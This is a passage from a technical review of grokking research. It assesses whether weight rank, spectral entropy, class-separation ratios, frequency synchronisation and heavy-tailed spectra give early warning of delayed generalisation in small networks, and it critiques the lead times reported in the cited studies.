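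The second fall began earlier, on average 1,888 steps before test accuracy reached the 95% onset. By then test accuracy averaged 34%, and in 28 of the 29 runs it had already passed 10%, a median of 1,750 steps earlier. Because the fall began after test accuracy started to rise but before the onset, this report classes it as coincident. The count of 28 slightly overstates the result, because in three runs test accuracy had briefly touched 10% at step 500 and fallen back. The start of the fall also could not be used to predict the onset during training, because Mehendale and Chopra place it where the decline reaches 20% of its peak rate, which is not known until the fall is well under way.

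Seven runs memorised without generalising: the thirtieth seed, three seeds with weight decay at 0.1, and three with it at 0.3. The effective rank in these runs fell by 15–23% from step 4,000 to the end of training, compared with about 60% in the runs that grokked. Some of the seven may only have needed more time, since test accuracy in the runs with weight decay at 0.3 had slowly risen to 9–13% by the end.

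The difference in rank appears only once a network generalises. At step 5,000, before any run had generalised, the 29 runs that later did so needed an average of 73.5 directions to account for 99% of the sum of the squared singular values, and the failed run with the same weight decay needed 75. At step 10,000, the 12 runs that had begun to generalise needed 43, the 17 that had not yet done so needed 77, and the failed run needed 84. A single failed run is weak evidence, but these results do not suggest that rank during the plateau indicates which networks will grok.

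### A fall that generalisation does not need

Mehendale and Chopra also trained 15 small MLPs with 128 hidden units and a mean-squared-error loss on 35% of the table. The rank of the first layer rose very slightly during memorisation and was still near its maximum when test accuracy reached 95%, at about step 12,600. It dropped 1% below its peak an average of 6,367 steps later, and did so after the onset in all 15 runs. The same order held in all 30 runs on two other tasks, multiplication modulo 97 and addition modulo 113. The fall in rank is a lagging measure here, because it happens when test accuracy is already 100%.

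The fall in effective rank is also mostly a by-product of the optimiser. AdamW divides each update by an estimate of the gradient's recent size plus a tiny constant, ε, which prevents division by zero. Late in training the gradients were so small that ε dominated, and AdamW behaved like gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 100,000. The effective rank fell because a few directions grew while the weaker half hardly changed in size. The largest singular value rose from 112 to 218.

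When Mehendale and Chopra raised ε a hundredfold from step 20,000 onwards, the late fall in effective rank disappeared. The rank ended at 117.8 instead of 104.8, and test accuracy stayed at 100%. Raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.1 also reduced the late fall, from 15% to 0.5%, but moved the onset of generalisation only from step 12,700 to step 13,400. This MLP generalises at about the same time and equally well whether or not its rank later falls.

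### Alarms in the runs that failed

The **Fourier participation ratio** looks for a different kind of structure in the weights. It measures how periodic they are, since the addition algorithm consists of waves. It is calculated for each hidden unit by taking the Fourier transform of the unit's weights over the 97 input numbers, scaling the magnitudes m so that their squares add up to 1, and summing their fourth powers, Σm⁴. A unit that follows a single cosine wave scores 1/2, because its Fourier transform has two equal peaks, each with m² = 1/2. Unstructured weights score about 0.02 to 0.03. Averaging the ratio over all units requires no labels and no knowledge of which frequencies the network will use, so it is a more practical candidate than the restricted and excluded losses.

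Mehendale and Chopra set an alarm to trigger when this average exceeded its early baseline by three standard deviations. It triggered before the onset in nearly every transformer that grokked, with a median lead of 7,625 steps when the baseline covered the first 2,500 steps. It also triggered in all seven transformers that never grokked and in all five MLPs that they trained on random labels.

In the MLPs, the length of the lead meant little because it depended on the researchers' choice of baseline window. The ratio rose steadily in every network and crossed the alarm threshold almost as soon as the window closed. Lengthening the window from 2,500 to 10,000 steps therefore cut the lead from 10,000 steps to 2,500.

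A similar alarm based on the concentration of the singular values was little better. For the transformers' MLP input matrix, it went off before the 95% onset in every run where it could have, but it also went off in all seven failed runs with the shorter baselines and in three of them with the longest. Spectra narrow somewhat even in networks that only memorise. The amount of narrowing distinguishes these networks from those that generalise, but only once test accuracy is already rising.

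### Counting the directions a network uses

Effective rank describes the spectrum of a matrix but does not show which directions affect the network's outputs. A more direct test is to delete the weakest singular directions one by one, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and find how few can remain, usually while keeping 99% of the network's test accuracy.

This criterion is flawed because it counts an answer as correct whenever its score is the highest, regardless of the margin by which it leads. Suppose that deleting some directions can change the gap between two scores by up to 1. If the correct answer's margin over the best wrong one is 0.5, the deletion can flip the prediction. If the margin has grown to 3, the prediction stays the same, although the deletion disturbs the scores just as much. As the margin grows during training, the count of necessary directions therefore falls,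 even if the network relies on as many directions as before.

Mehendale and Chopra observed this in their MLPs. Between steps 12,500 and 20,000, just after the onset, the count based on accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 of the 128 directions. This apparent simplification coincided with a more than fourfold increase in the median margin. They also counted the directions needed to keep the network's outputs within 10% of their original values, a criterion that does not depend on the margin. That count was 122 both shortly before the onset and at step 20,000, and it was lower, at 116, in the untrained network.

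In the transformers, by contrast, the weight matrices really did narrow. Three thousand steps before the onset, when test accuracy averaged 16%, each matrix needed between 27 and 53 directions to keep the outputs within 10%. At the onset it needed 11 to 17, and 3,000 steps later 9 to 14. In three of the four matrices, half of the drop had happened by 740 to 960 steps before the onset, when test accuracy was about 60%. The fourth, the embedding, reached its halfway point only at the onset. Transformers that never grokked narrowed slowly and ended two to nine times wider than those that did.

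In the MLP input matrix, the output count had fallen halfway nearly 1,800 steps before the effective rank was falling fastest. This is probably because the network stops using a direction before weight decay has removed it. After 1,000 steps of weight decay, an unused direction still has more than a third of its size and still counts towards the effective rank. Even so, the fall in the output count only coincides with generalisation. Its halfway point also came about a thousand steps after that of the restricted loss, which Nanda and colleagues built from the network's known frequencies.

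### Forcing the rank down

If low rank caused generalisation, networks with low-rank matrices should grok sooner. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing a weight matrix W as a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows. This caps the rank of W at r from the first step.

Splitting W into A and B also affects training in ways unrelated to the rank limit. The optimiser updates A and B separately, which changes the effective step sizes and can speed up learning. Weight decay on A and B also penalises the sum of W's singular values (its nuclear norm), because ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² is always at least twice that sum. The baseline should therefore be a factorised matrix whose inner dimension is large enough not to limit the rank. The table gives the mean step at which test accuracy reached 95% among the runs that got there, with the number of those runs in brackets.

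| Rank limit | Transformer, MLP input matrix | Transformer, embedding | MLP, first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary matrix | 10,500 (5 of 5) | 10,500 (5 of 5) | 12,483 (3 of 3) |
| None, factorised | 14,100 (5 of 5) | 18,050 (5 of 5) | 1,667 (3 of 3) |
| 64 | not tested | not tested | 2,450 (3 of 3) |
| 32 | 14,350 (5 of 5) | 15,750 (1 of 5) | 4,133 (3 of 3) |
| 24 | 16,312 (4 of 5) | 16,312 (4 of 5) | not tested |
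| 16 | 16,417 (3 of 5) | none (0 of 5) | none (0 of 3) |
| 8 | 12,500 (1 of 5) | none (0 of 5) | none (0 of 3) |

In the MLP column, all of the speed-up came from factorising the weight matrix, not from capping its rank. The factorised network with no cap reached the onset seven times sooner than the network with an ordinary matrix, while the one capped at rank 32 reached it three times sooner. The cap therefore slowed grokking by a factor of 2.5. Comparing the capped network only with the ordinary one would wrongly suggest that low rank helps.

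In the transformer, capping the rank of the MLP input matrix either did not change the onset of grokking or made grokking later and less reliable. Capping the rank of the embedding prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs, even though the finished embedding needs only about 8 directions and a cap of 16 leaves enough room for them. The network may need spare directions while it is still finding the solution. The averages for the tightest caps are unreliable because they include only the runs that succeeded. With five seeds per setting, even the order of the results can be erratic. For example, the embedding did better at rank 24 than at rank 32.

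Capping the rank is crude, whereas a penalty on the nuclear norm encourages low rank without imposing a limit. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) contrasts hard rank limits with its own method, a soft penalty under which the training signal can still maintain or regrow a direction needed for the task. Mehendale and Chopra added a nuclear-norm penalty to the first layer of their MLP. At a suitable strength, it reduced the effective rank at step 11,500 from 116 to about 79, well before the network generalised, and delayed the onset of generalisation from step 12,700 to step 16,200. Weaker penalties had almost no effect, and stronger ones prevented learning altogether.

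This is compatible with the grokking that Notsawo and colleagues produced with a penalty of the same kind. They used it in place of weight decay, whereas this MLP groks without either, so the penalty had nothing to supply and could only get in the way. (A regulariser that penalises the entropy of the spectrum directly belongs with the work on compressibility.)

Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking, not its cause. Their interventions show that imposing low rank from the first step does not speed up generalisation. But capping rank at the start differs from pruning directions once the solution exists, so the interventions leave open whether removing directions at the transition contributes to the rise in accuracy. In the transformers, the outputs narrowed to fewer directions just as the memorised components disappeared. Nanda and colleagues attributed the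 sudden drop in test loss to this clean-up of memorised components.

### Rank at the onset and rank after convergence

*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) shows that the onset of grokking is too early to measure the rank of a network's solution, although researchers often measure solutions at that point. In the main experiment, Truong trained MLPs with an embedding on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps. Truong held the weight norm at various multiples of its usual onset value, using the same clamp as in the weight-norm experiments, and computed the effective rank of the embedding from its squared singular values.

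When test accuracy reached 90%, the rank was typically three to five times its eventual value. In the networks that grokked fastest on addition, it fell from about 50 at the onset to about 7. Networks with similar ranks at the onset could also end up with very different ones. Two neighbouring clamp settings gave ranks of 46 and 48 at the onset, but the first network settled at 42 and the second at 12. The first network levelled off near 99% accuracy even though its embedding had barely compressed, which fits the evidence from Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs that generalisation does not depend on a fall in rank.

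The clamp did not cause the rank at onset to overstate the settled rank. With ordinary weight decay, the median rank still fell from 37 at onset to 18 on addition, and from 23 to 3 on parity, a task without modular arithmetic. The overstatement was smaller in a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm, where the rank at onset was about 1.3 to 1.5 times the settled value.

Truong also measured how long the rank took to settle after the 90% onset. The median lag was 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication in the MLPs, and about 27,000 in the transformer. Truong presents this as a correction to Yunis and colleagues, who had found that low rank coincides with the drop in loss. These lags also look far from the 905 steps in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers. Much of the disagreement disappears when we compare the events that each paper timed.

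| Network | Matrix | Event | Average or median steps after the onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Mehendale and Chopra | MLP input | Second fall begins | −1,888 |
| Transformer, Mehendale and Chopra | MLP input | Fall is steepest | 905 |
| MLP, Mehendale and Chopra | First layer | Rank drops 1% below its peak | 6,367 |
| MLP, Mehendale and Chopra | First layer | Fall is steepest | 9,667 |
| MLP, Truong | Embedding | Fall is 90% complete | 17,000–18,000 |
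| Transformer, Truong | Embedding | Fall is 90% complete | about 27,000 |

Mehendale and Chopra dated the beginning and the steepest point of the fall, while Truong dated its end. A fall that begins with the rise in accuracy can take another 20,000 steps to finish, so Truong's lag does not refute the claim that the two start together. The length of the lag also depends mostly on the threshold chosen. Truong counted the rank as settled once 90% of its drop after the onset was complete. In the addition MLPs, requiring 80% gives a lag of 11,500 steps and requiring 95% gives 24,750. Each halving of the remaining distance takes about 6,500 more steps, as expected from a long exponential tail.

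The choice of matrix also affects the result. Truong followed the embedding, and in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers the embedding narrowed later than the other three matrices they tracked. Training length limits the lag each study could detect, since a transformer trained for only 25,000 steps cannot show a lag of 27,000 steps. The threshold for the onset matters much less. When Truong moved it from 90% to 99%, the lag on addition changed only from 18,000 steps to 20,000.

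Even a long run may end before the rank reaches its final value, because the rank can level off and then drop much later. In some of Truong's MLPs with weak weight decay, it held steady at about 22 after the onset and eventually fell to about 4, while the weight norm roughly doubled.

The network's architecture also affects how much of the fall comes before the onset. In Truong's runs, 87% of the embedding's total fall in rank came before the onset in a transformer without LayerNorm, 25% in the same transformer with LayerNorm, and 66% in an MLP. These runs used few seeds, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

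The figure of 0.87 doesn't establish that rank is an early sign in networks without LayerNorm, because it includes everything since the first step. Part of that is the decay of the random starting weights, which also lowers the rank in networks that never grok. Mehendale and Chopra found that 63% of the fall in their transformers' MLP input matrix came after the onset when they measured from the plateau, but only about 32% when they included the initial decay.

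It is not clear why LayerNorm postpones the compression. One possibility is that a network insensitive to scale can reach correct answers while the embedding still has high rank. Truong tested this by adding a simpler normalisation that only rescales the embedding's output, and decided in advance that a share below 0.40 would support the explanation. The share was 0.90, about the same as with no normalisation. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, applies a learned gain and acts at several points in the network, and Truong has not yet tested these features separately.

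## Do internal representations change before test accuracy does?

The norm and the rank both describe a network's weights, which don't change with the input. An **activation** is the number one unit produces for a given input, and a layer's activations for that input make up its **representation** of the input. If a network reorganises its representations before it starts answering held-out questions correctly, measuring them during the plateau could give early warning of grokking.

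Weights and representations can change separately. When a layer's inputs vary in only three directions, multiplying them by a weight matrix gives outputs that vary in at most three directions, even if the matrix has full rank. Swapping the embedding vectors of two numbers leaves the embedding's singular values unchanged but changes how the network represents almost every sum containing either number. The drawback of measuring representations is that researchers have to choose inputs to run through the network and, for several of the measures below, know the correct answers.

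### The entropy of the activations

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how many directions the final representation uses. Their one-layer transformer passes 128 activations to its last matrix. Every 200 steps, they ran the same 512 training pairs through the network and computed the covariance matrix of these activations, which records how strongly each two of them vary together. Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along d perpendicular directions. With p_k = λ_k/Σλⱼ, the normalised spectral entropy is

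H̃ = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln d.

H̃ equals 1 when the variance is spread evenly over all d directions and 0 when all of it lies along one. If the variance is spread evenly over only k directions, H̃ is ln k / ln d. With 128 activations, a value of 0.78 therefore corresponds to about 44 directions and 0.609 to about 19. The measure is a logarithmic form of the effective rank, applied to activations instead of weights. It needs no labels, and held-out pairs gave almost the same values as training pairs.

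The main experiment trained models on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, using ten seeds. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 500 steps, and test accuracy reached 99% after 14,360 on average. In between, the entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.609. Truong and colleagues report that it crossed 0.609 before the onset of grokking in all ten runs, by an average of 1,020 steps. In a repeat with five seeds, they found that the main directions of the representation grew to resemble Fourier waves of the answer as the entropy fell. The entropy therefore seems to track the formation of the addition algorithm, and measuring it doesn't require knowing that algorithm in advance.

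The threshold of 0.609, however, is the average entropy at the onset in the same ten runs. Individual runs had values between 0.584 and 0.654 at that step, so a run at the upper end had probably not fallen to 0.609 when its test accuracy reached 99%. In the five-seed repeat, three runs were still above the threshold at the onset, at 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654. The entropy was falling steadily, so an alarm at 0.609 would have come too late in all three. The result for "all ten runs" appears to come from another alarm, which goes off when the entropy drops by more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps. The paper gives the same average lead of 1,020 steps for both alarms.

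That lead is measured back from when test accuracy reached 99%, not from when it began to rise. In Mehendale and Chopra's similar transformers, test accuracy typically took more than 3,000 steps to rise from 10% to 95%. If the networks here behaved similarly, their test accuracy was already rising when either alarm went off, and the sharp fall in entropy coincided with the rise. Entropy also declined slowly throughout the plateau, before the rise began. Over the whole run it fell by only about 0.012 per 1,000 steps on average, a quarter of the rate that triggers the second alarm. This slow decline has no distinct feature that would show when the rise will start.

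Truong and colleagues fitted a formula to predict how many steps remain until the onset of grokking, ΔT = C₁(H̃ − 0.609)^γ, where H̃ is the entropy, C₁ is 245,000 and γ is 1.65. At an entropy of 0.709, it predicts about 5,500 more steps. The fit explains about half of the variance in the remaining time (R² = 0.54), while a similar fit to the weight norm explains 7%. For a single run, the 95% interval is roughly ±6,000 steps, which is wide given that the average onset is at step 14,360.

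The paper also gives two figures that make the forecast look better. The average error of 4.1% applies to the last step before the onset, when a forecast of "now" would be almost perfect. The advance warning of 12,370 steps is counted from the first step at which the forecast came within 20% of the true onset, a step that can be identified only once the onset is known.

The threshold also varies with the task. It was 0.589 for multiplication and 0.655 for composing permutations of five objects. On permutations, the alarm for a sudden drop preceded the onset in only five of ten runs. The paper recommends calibrating the threshold on three to five completed runs of each new task, so the entropy, like the weight norm, has no reference value for a first run.

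Low entropy does not guarantee generalisation either. An MLP trained on addition modulo 41 memorised its training pairs within 500 steps, and its entropy then fell from 0.76 to 0.15. Its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps, so any of these thresholds would have given a false alarm. Truong and colleagues conclude that a fall in entropy is necessary but not sufficient, and suggest that MLPs lack attention's built-in tendency to learn Fourier waves. But MLPs grokked modular addition in several experiments described earlier, including those with the norm clamp. The failure may therefore be due more to this run's settings than to MLPs in general. If so, a badly configured transformer could give the same false alarm.

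### Mixing the representations

To test whether the fall in entropy matters for generalisation, Truong and colleagues blended 0.9 of each example's representation z with 0.1 of its neighbour's in the training batch. They trained the network to give the first example's answer from both the original and the blended version. All ten runs still grokked, but on average 5,020 steps later than the unaltered runs (p = 0.044). In another 30 runs, they also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of the unaltered runs. Of these, 28 grokked, with an average delay of 8,304 steps (p = 0.00005). They conclude that the fall in entropy, not the norm, mainly determines when grokking occurs.

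Blending does not directly keep the entropy high, though. The neighbours in a batch are random, so the blended representations have 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 times the original covariance, apart from sampling noise. Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, which leaves the normalised entropy unchanged. Any effect on the entropy must come from what the network learns under this harder training task. Blending could slow learning, which would delay both the fall in entropy and the rise in test accuracy. The paper acknowledges that blending may disturb the gradients and the optimiser's running averages.

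The evidence that low entropy is necessary also seems inconsistent. According to the paper, blending keeps the entropy from falling below 0.609, yet all ten networks with blending generalised. Either blending only delayed the fall below this threshold, or a network can generalise without crossing it.

An overlapping group of authors ran the norm clamp experiment, in which larger weights alone delayed the onset. Both findings can hold, because several factors can affect the timing. Blending still causes a delay when the norm is matched, so at least some of its effect comes by another route. But the delay was more than 3,000 steps longer with the norm matched than without, which suggests that the norm, or the rescaling, also influenced the onset. Ranking the two causes would require an experiment that varies both. A useful first step would be to record the entropy in clamped runs, to see whether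 larger weights also postpone its fall.

### Distances between classes

Entropy takes no account of which inputs lie close together. In modular addition, 3 + 4 and 90 + 14 have the same answer modulo 97, so a network that has learned the rule might represent them similarly even if it has seen only one of them. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, turned this idea into a measure called the inter/intra-class distance ratio. A class here is the set of inputs with the same answer, and its centroid μ_c is the average of their representations. The ratio is

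ILDR = Inter / (Intra + ε),

where Inter is the mean squared distance between pairs of centroids, Intra is the mean squared distance of inputs from their own centroid, averaged over the classes, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a representation is a single number, and two classes have members at 0 and 2 and at 9 and 11. The centroids are 1 and 10, Inter is 81, Intra is 1, and the ratio is 81. If the members move to −3 and 5 and to 6 and 14, the centroids stay where they are, but the ratio drops to about 5.

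Golwala's alarm goes off when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In all eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, it went off before the onset of grokking, defined as 95% test accuracy. It went off 950 steps earlier on average, with a standard deviation of 250. An alarm for a 25% fall in the weight norm went off 450 steps after the onset on average.

In a separate experiment with five seeds, Golwala measured test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm, to see whether training could stop there. It was 35%, 32%, 37%, 7% and 99%. Only the run at 7% clearly had its alarm before test accuracy began to rise, and its onset came 2,000 steps after the alarm. In the other four, test accuracy was probably already rising or about to rise, so on this task the ratio mostly changes at about the same time as test accuracy.

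Much longer leads appear in the experiments with other tasks and settings, most of which used a single seed per setting. The ILDR alarm led the onset by 2,900 steps for division and 14,800 for permutations of five objects. In the permutation run, however, the weight-norm alarm also led, by 12,600 steps, so the long lead was not unique to ILDR. With more training data the lead disappeared. The ILDR alarm came 500 steps after the onset when 40% of the table was available for training, and at the same step as the onset when 50% was. Golwala attributes this to the representation and the accuracy changing together. But those networks reached the onset at steps 3,000 and 3,100, and the alarm needs a baseline from step 3,000, so it could hardly have come before the onset in either.

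ILDR also requires labelled held-out examples, up to 1,500 in these experiments. Using held-out examples keeps memorised training examples from inflating the ratio, but anyone who has them can compute test accuracy directly, with less computation. One evaluation of ILDR took about 41 times as long as a training step.

When the alarm went off, Golwala raised or lowered the learning rate or the weight decay rather than changing the ratio directly. Cutting weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1 moved the average onset from step 5,567 to step 16,267. When the learning rate was cut tenfold, only one of three networks grokked within 20,000 steps. Such cuts would probably slow grokking whenever they were made, and the experiment did not compare them with the same cuts at another time. It confirms that the optimiser settings affect the onset, but it does not show that separating the classes causes generalisation.

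*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova et al., 2025) measured nearly the inverse of ILDR on training examples, dividing the spread within classes by the distance between them. In a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, the spread fell sharply as the network generalised, but it had already begun to fall during memorisation. A network can cluster training examples with the same answer without placing new ones correctly, so a version of ILDR that avoided held-out labels would be prone to false alarms. Han and colleagues also trained image classifiers with a penalty that kept the classes from clustering tightly, and test accuracy did not suffer. These classifiers were not grokking, but the result makes it unlikely that generalisation in general requires tight clusters.

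### Rank of the features, and the final layer

Before these measures were proposed, Fan and colleagues had suggested the rank of a layer's activations, or **feature rank**, as a better indicator than the weight norm. They counted the singular values of the activations' covariance matrix that exceeded a tolerance. In a 12-layer MLP on MNIST, the feature ranks began to fall as test accuracy began to rise, and they fell furthest in the later layers. With 7,000 training images, though, the ranks fell from the start of training, rose during the first surge in accuracy and fell again during the second. A falling rank alone would therefore have signalled generalisation too early. Fan and colleagues also judged the timing from plotted curves and did not measure any lead over test accuracy.

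They also trained a new linear classifier on each layer's activations, a method known as linear probing. The probes' accuracy on test images rose together with the network's own. This comparison helps show whether low test accuracy arises because the representations do not yet separate unseen examples by class, or because the network's final matrix misclassifies examples that the representations already separate.

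Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, separated these possibilities by writing the network as f(x) = Wφ(x), where φ(x) is the final representation of the input x and W is the last matrix, or readout. They measured the quality of the representation by its critical dimension, which is the smallest number of random directions onto which the representations can be projected so that flat boundaries still separate the classes at least half the time. A lower number means the classes are easier to tell apart.

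They trained MLPs and transformers on modular addition, permutations and sparse parity, with three seeds each. In every combination, the critical dimension began to fall before test accuracy rose steeply. Roughly 20–80% of the total fall on training examples came before that rise, but only 5–50% on test examples. Kumar and colleagues had explained grokking as a switch from "lazy" training, in which the representation barely changes, to "rich" training, in which it reorganises. The early fall counts against a strict version of that account. It is less convincing as a warning sign, because these percentages include changes from when the network was still memorising, and at 5% there is little early movement to detect. Computing the critical dimension also requires labels.

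To study the readout, Chou and colleagues measured how closely similarity between representations matches similarity between labels, which determines how easily a linear readout can learn the labels. Before generalisation, the match was much better on training examples than on test examples. The gap peaked at about the time training accuracy reached 100%, then shrank towards zero as the network grokked. They describe this as a readout biased towards the training data. But for a linear final layer, the similarity depends only on φ(x) and not on W, so the gap is equally a sign that the representation itself organises training examples better than unseen ones.

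The split is more revealing on MNIST, where Chou and colleagues repeated the grokking recipe of Liu and colleagues. The representation got worse before test accuracy rose, as the probes became less accurate and the critical dimension increased. The network also had a larger gap between training and test accuracy than the probes did, a sign that its readout was overfitting. Both problems and the delay disappeared with ordinary initial weights and the full training set. Chou and colleagues call the grokking produced by this recipe spurious grokking. Fan and colleagues used a similar recipe, so their results on feature rank may not apply to modular arithmetic.

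### The shape of the embedding

The **intrinsic dimension** of a set of vectors is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within it, which can be smaller than the number of directions the vectors span. For example, points on a curved line in three-dimensional space can span three directions, but one coordinate is enough to locate a point along the line. In his audit of rank measurements, Truong describes a 2022 experiment by Brown and colleagues on modular division, in which the intrinsic dimension of the last layer's activations rose briefly as the networks started to generalise and then fell below its earlier level. Monitoring only for a fall in dimension would therefore have missed the start of the transition.

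Researchers can also look for loops. A network that turns numbers into angles may place them around a circle, and persistent homology can detect this from the distances between their vectors. The method joins points that are closer than some distance, gradually increases that distance, and records how long each loop lasts before it fills in. Loops that last over a wide range of distances are unlikely to be noise. In 2026, Truong, Tang and colleagues found that the persistence of loops in the embedding rose sharply with generalisation, but about 1,000 steps after test accuracy did, which was too late to serve as a warning in that experiment. The dimension of the embedding around each point dropped before the loop became apparent.

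### Units that agree on a frequency

Some measures test for the algorithm directly in the activations. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) averages each hidden unit's activation over all inputs with the same answer, then finds the strongest frequency in those averages. If s is the share of units whose strongest frequency is the most common one, and R is the number of possible frequencies, the synchronisation score is (s − 1/R)/(1 − 1/R). The score is 0 when the units are split evenly among the frequencies and 1 when all units share one frequency.

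The first version of the paper reported that this kind of measure led grokking by roughly 500–3,000 steps on modular addition, and called it a causal precursor. Sivasankar later withdrew the causal and predictive claims because the supporting intervention had changed the weight decay, not the synchronisation, and the significance test was faulty. The new version replaces the addition results with results on multiplication and several other group operations, using 20 seeds per task.

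Multiplication shows how much the measure depends on knowing the structure of the task. The answers show no clear waves in numerical order, but they do when listed as successive powers of a suitable number. For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7, from 3⁰ to 3⁵, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying these numbers adds their exponents, so 2 × 6, or 3² × 3³, gives 3⁵, which is 5. Sivasankar computed the score from the same activations with the answers in different orders, and counted a network as synchronised when the score stayed at 0.50 or above for 500 steps. The table gives the average lead over 95% test accuracy, with the number of runs that synchronised in brackets.

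| Modulus | Order of powers | Numerical order | Random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1,960 (20 of 20) | −2,311 (18 of 20) | −2,929 (17 of 20) |
| 97 | 1,237 (19 of 20) | −1,327 (11 of 20) | −1,143 (7 of 20) |
| 113 | 405 (20 of 20) | −2,306 (18 of 20) | −2,300 (17 of 20) |

The same networks therefore appear to synchronise before or after the onset depending on how the researcher lists the answers. Part of the difference comes from the fixed threshold, because even untrained networks score higher when the answers are listed in the order of powers. When Sivasankar instead required an equal rise above the untrained level, the order of powers still came first in at least 16 of 20 runs at every modulus. The measure requires knowing the answers to all the inputs and what kind of solution to expect but, unlike the restricted loss, does not require knowing which frequencies a network will choose.

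Even the positive leads are weak evidence of a useful signal, because anything that changes while a network fits its training data will change long before the onset. In all 179 runs that grokked, the network had memorised its training data before the onset, and on average memorisation preceded the onset by more steps than synchronisation did. The same comparison applies to the entropy experiments, where training accuracy reached 100% nearly 14,000 steps before the onset.

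A better test is whether runs that synchronise earlier also generalise earlier. Across the nine tasks, the rank correlation between the two times was only 0.18. In eight of the nine, the gap between synchronisation and onset varied more across seeds than the onset step did. For those eight tasks, adding the average gap to a run's synchronisation step would therefore give a worse forecast than predicting the average onset step for every run.

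## What does the shape of a weight matrix's spectrum reveal?

Effective rank reduces a spectrum to a count of directions, and very different spectra can give the same count. Ten equal singular values can give the same effective rank as one large value followed by dozens of progressively smaller ones, but the shape of the spectrum distinguishes them. Researchers can also compare that shape with the spectrum of random weights to identify directions that training has strengthened.

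### Random weights and heavy tails

Most work on spectral shape uses eigenvalues instead of singular values. For a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M, the matrix WᵀW/N has M eigenvalues, and each is a squared singular value of W divided by N. Suppose the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance s². If the matrix is large, a histogram of its eigenvalues follows the **Marchenko-Pastur curve**,

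ρ(λ) = Q√((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πs²λ), with λ± = s²(1 ± 1/√Q)² and Q = N/M.

The curve is zero outside the two edges λ₋ and λ₊. For a 784 × 200 layer with s² = 1, the edges are at 0.24 and 2.27, so an eigenvalue of 10 would almost certainly not be due to chance.

In trained networks, the histogram often continues past the upper edge in a long tail. Researchers describe this tail by choosing a cut-off λ_min and fitting a power law, ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α), to the eigenvalues above it. A lower exponent α means a heavier tail. The share of tail eigenvalues above k times the cut-off is k^(−(α−1)), so about one in 1,000 is above ten times the cut-off when α is 4, one in 100 when α is 3, and one in ten when α is 2.

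*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020) used α to compare finished networks from their weights alone. Under the theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation, a layer with α above about 5 or 6 is close to random, one between 2 and 6 is well trained, and one below 2 has probably overfitted, with 2 as the ideal value. If these thresholds held for grokking, α could track its onset without data and, unlike the weight norm or the spectral entropy, without a reference value from completed runs.

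### α in networks that grok

In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a three-layer MLP with 200 units per hidden layer on 1,000 MNIST images. Following Liu and colleagues, they started with weights eight times the usual size, but they used no weight decay in the main experiment and trained for ten million steps. Training accuracy levelled off between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Test accuracy climbed after about step 100,000 and peaked near step 1,000,000.

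In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) also trained a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm on addition modulo 113. They do not state its weight decay.

| Network | Matrix | α before generalisation | α at high test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP on MNIST | First layer | 5.0 ± 0.7 | 3.6 ± 0.5 |
| MLP on MNIST | Second layer | 2.9 ± 0.7 | 2.3 ± 0.2 |
| MLP on MNIST | Average of the two | 4.0 ± 0.6 | 2.9 ± 0.2 |
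| Transformer on addition | Average of eight | 4.10 | 2.02 |

Prakash and Martin conclude from their plots of the MLP that α drops sharply as test accuracy rises, which would make α a coincident measure. But they give no lead time, and the timings they report conflict with that conclusion. They put the drop in α between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and the rise in test accuracy after step 100,000. If both timings are right, α dropped first, but training accuracy was still reaching its maximum then, so the drop could be a sign of memorisation. The values in the table come from about steps 100,000 and 1,000,000, so at least part of the fall in α accompanied the rise in test accuracy.

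The MLP also generalised well before α reached its supposed ideal of 2. Average α was still 2.9 when test accuracy peaked, and it reached 2 only as test accuracy was deteriorating. Prakash and Martin attribute this delay to the small dataset. Whatever the cause, α reached 2 too late for that threshold to predict grokking.

The transformer seems to fit the theory better. All eight matrices had a lower α in the generalising phase than before it, and the average was almost exactly 2. But four of the eight were below 2, in the range that the theory associates with overfitting, even though test accuracy averaged 97%. The timing is again unclear, because test accuracy already averaged 40% in the phase labelled "before grokking".

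A variation on the MNIST experiment shows how α might provide information that the weight norm does not. When the initial weights were four times their usual size instead of eight, average α fell from 6.4 to 2.7 between the first two phases, while the norm fell only from 17.5 to 16.8. However, training accuracy averaged 73% in the first phase, so the network had not yet memorised its training data. Much of the fall in α may therefore have come from ordinary fitting.

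Later in the main MNIST experiment, test accuracy fell to about 50% and average α fell to 1.1, although training accuracy stayed perfect. Prakash and Martin first reported that α dropped below 2 before this loss of generalisation, but in their follow-up they reported that it dropped just after. In the transformer, test accuracy also fell, but α rose to 3.9.

### Correlation traps

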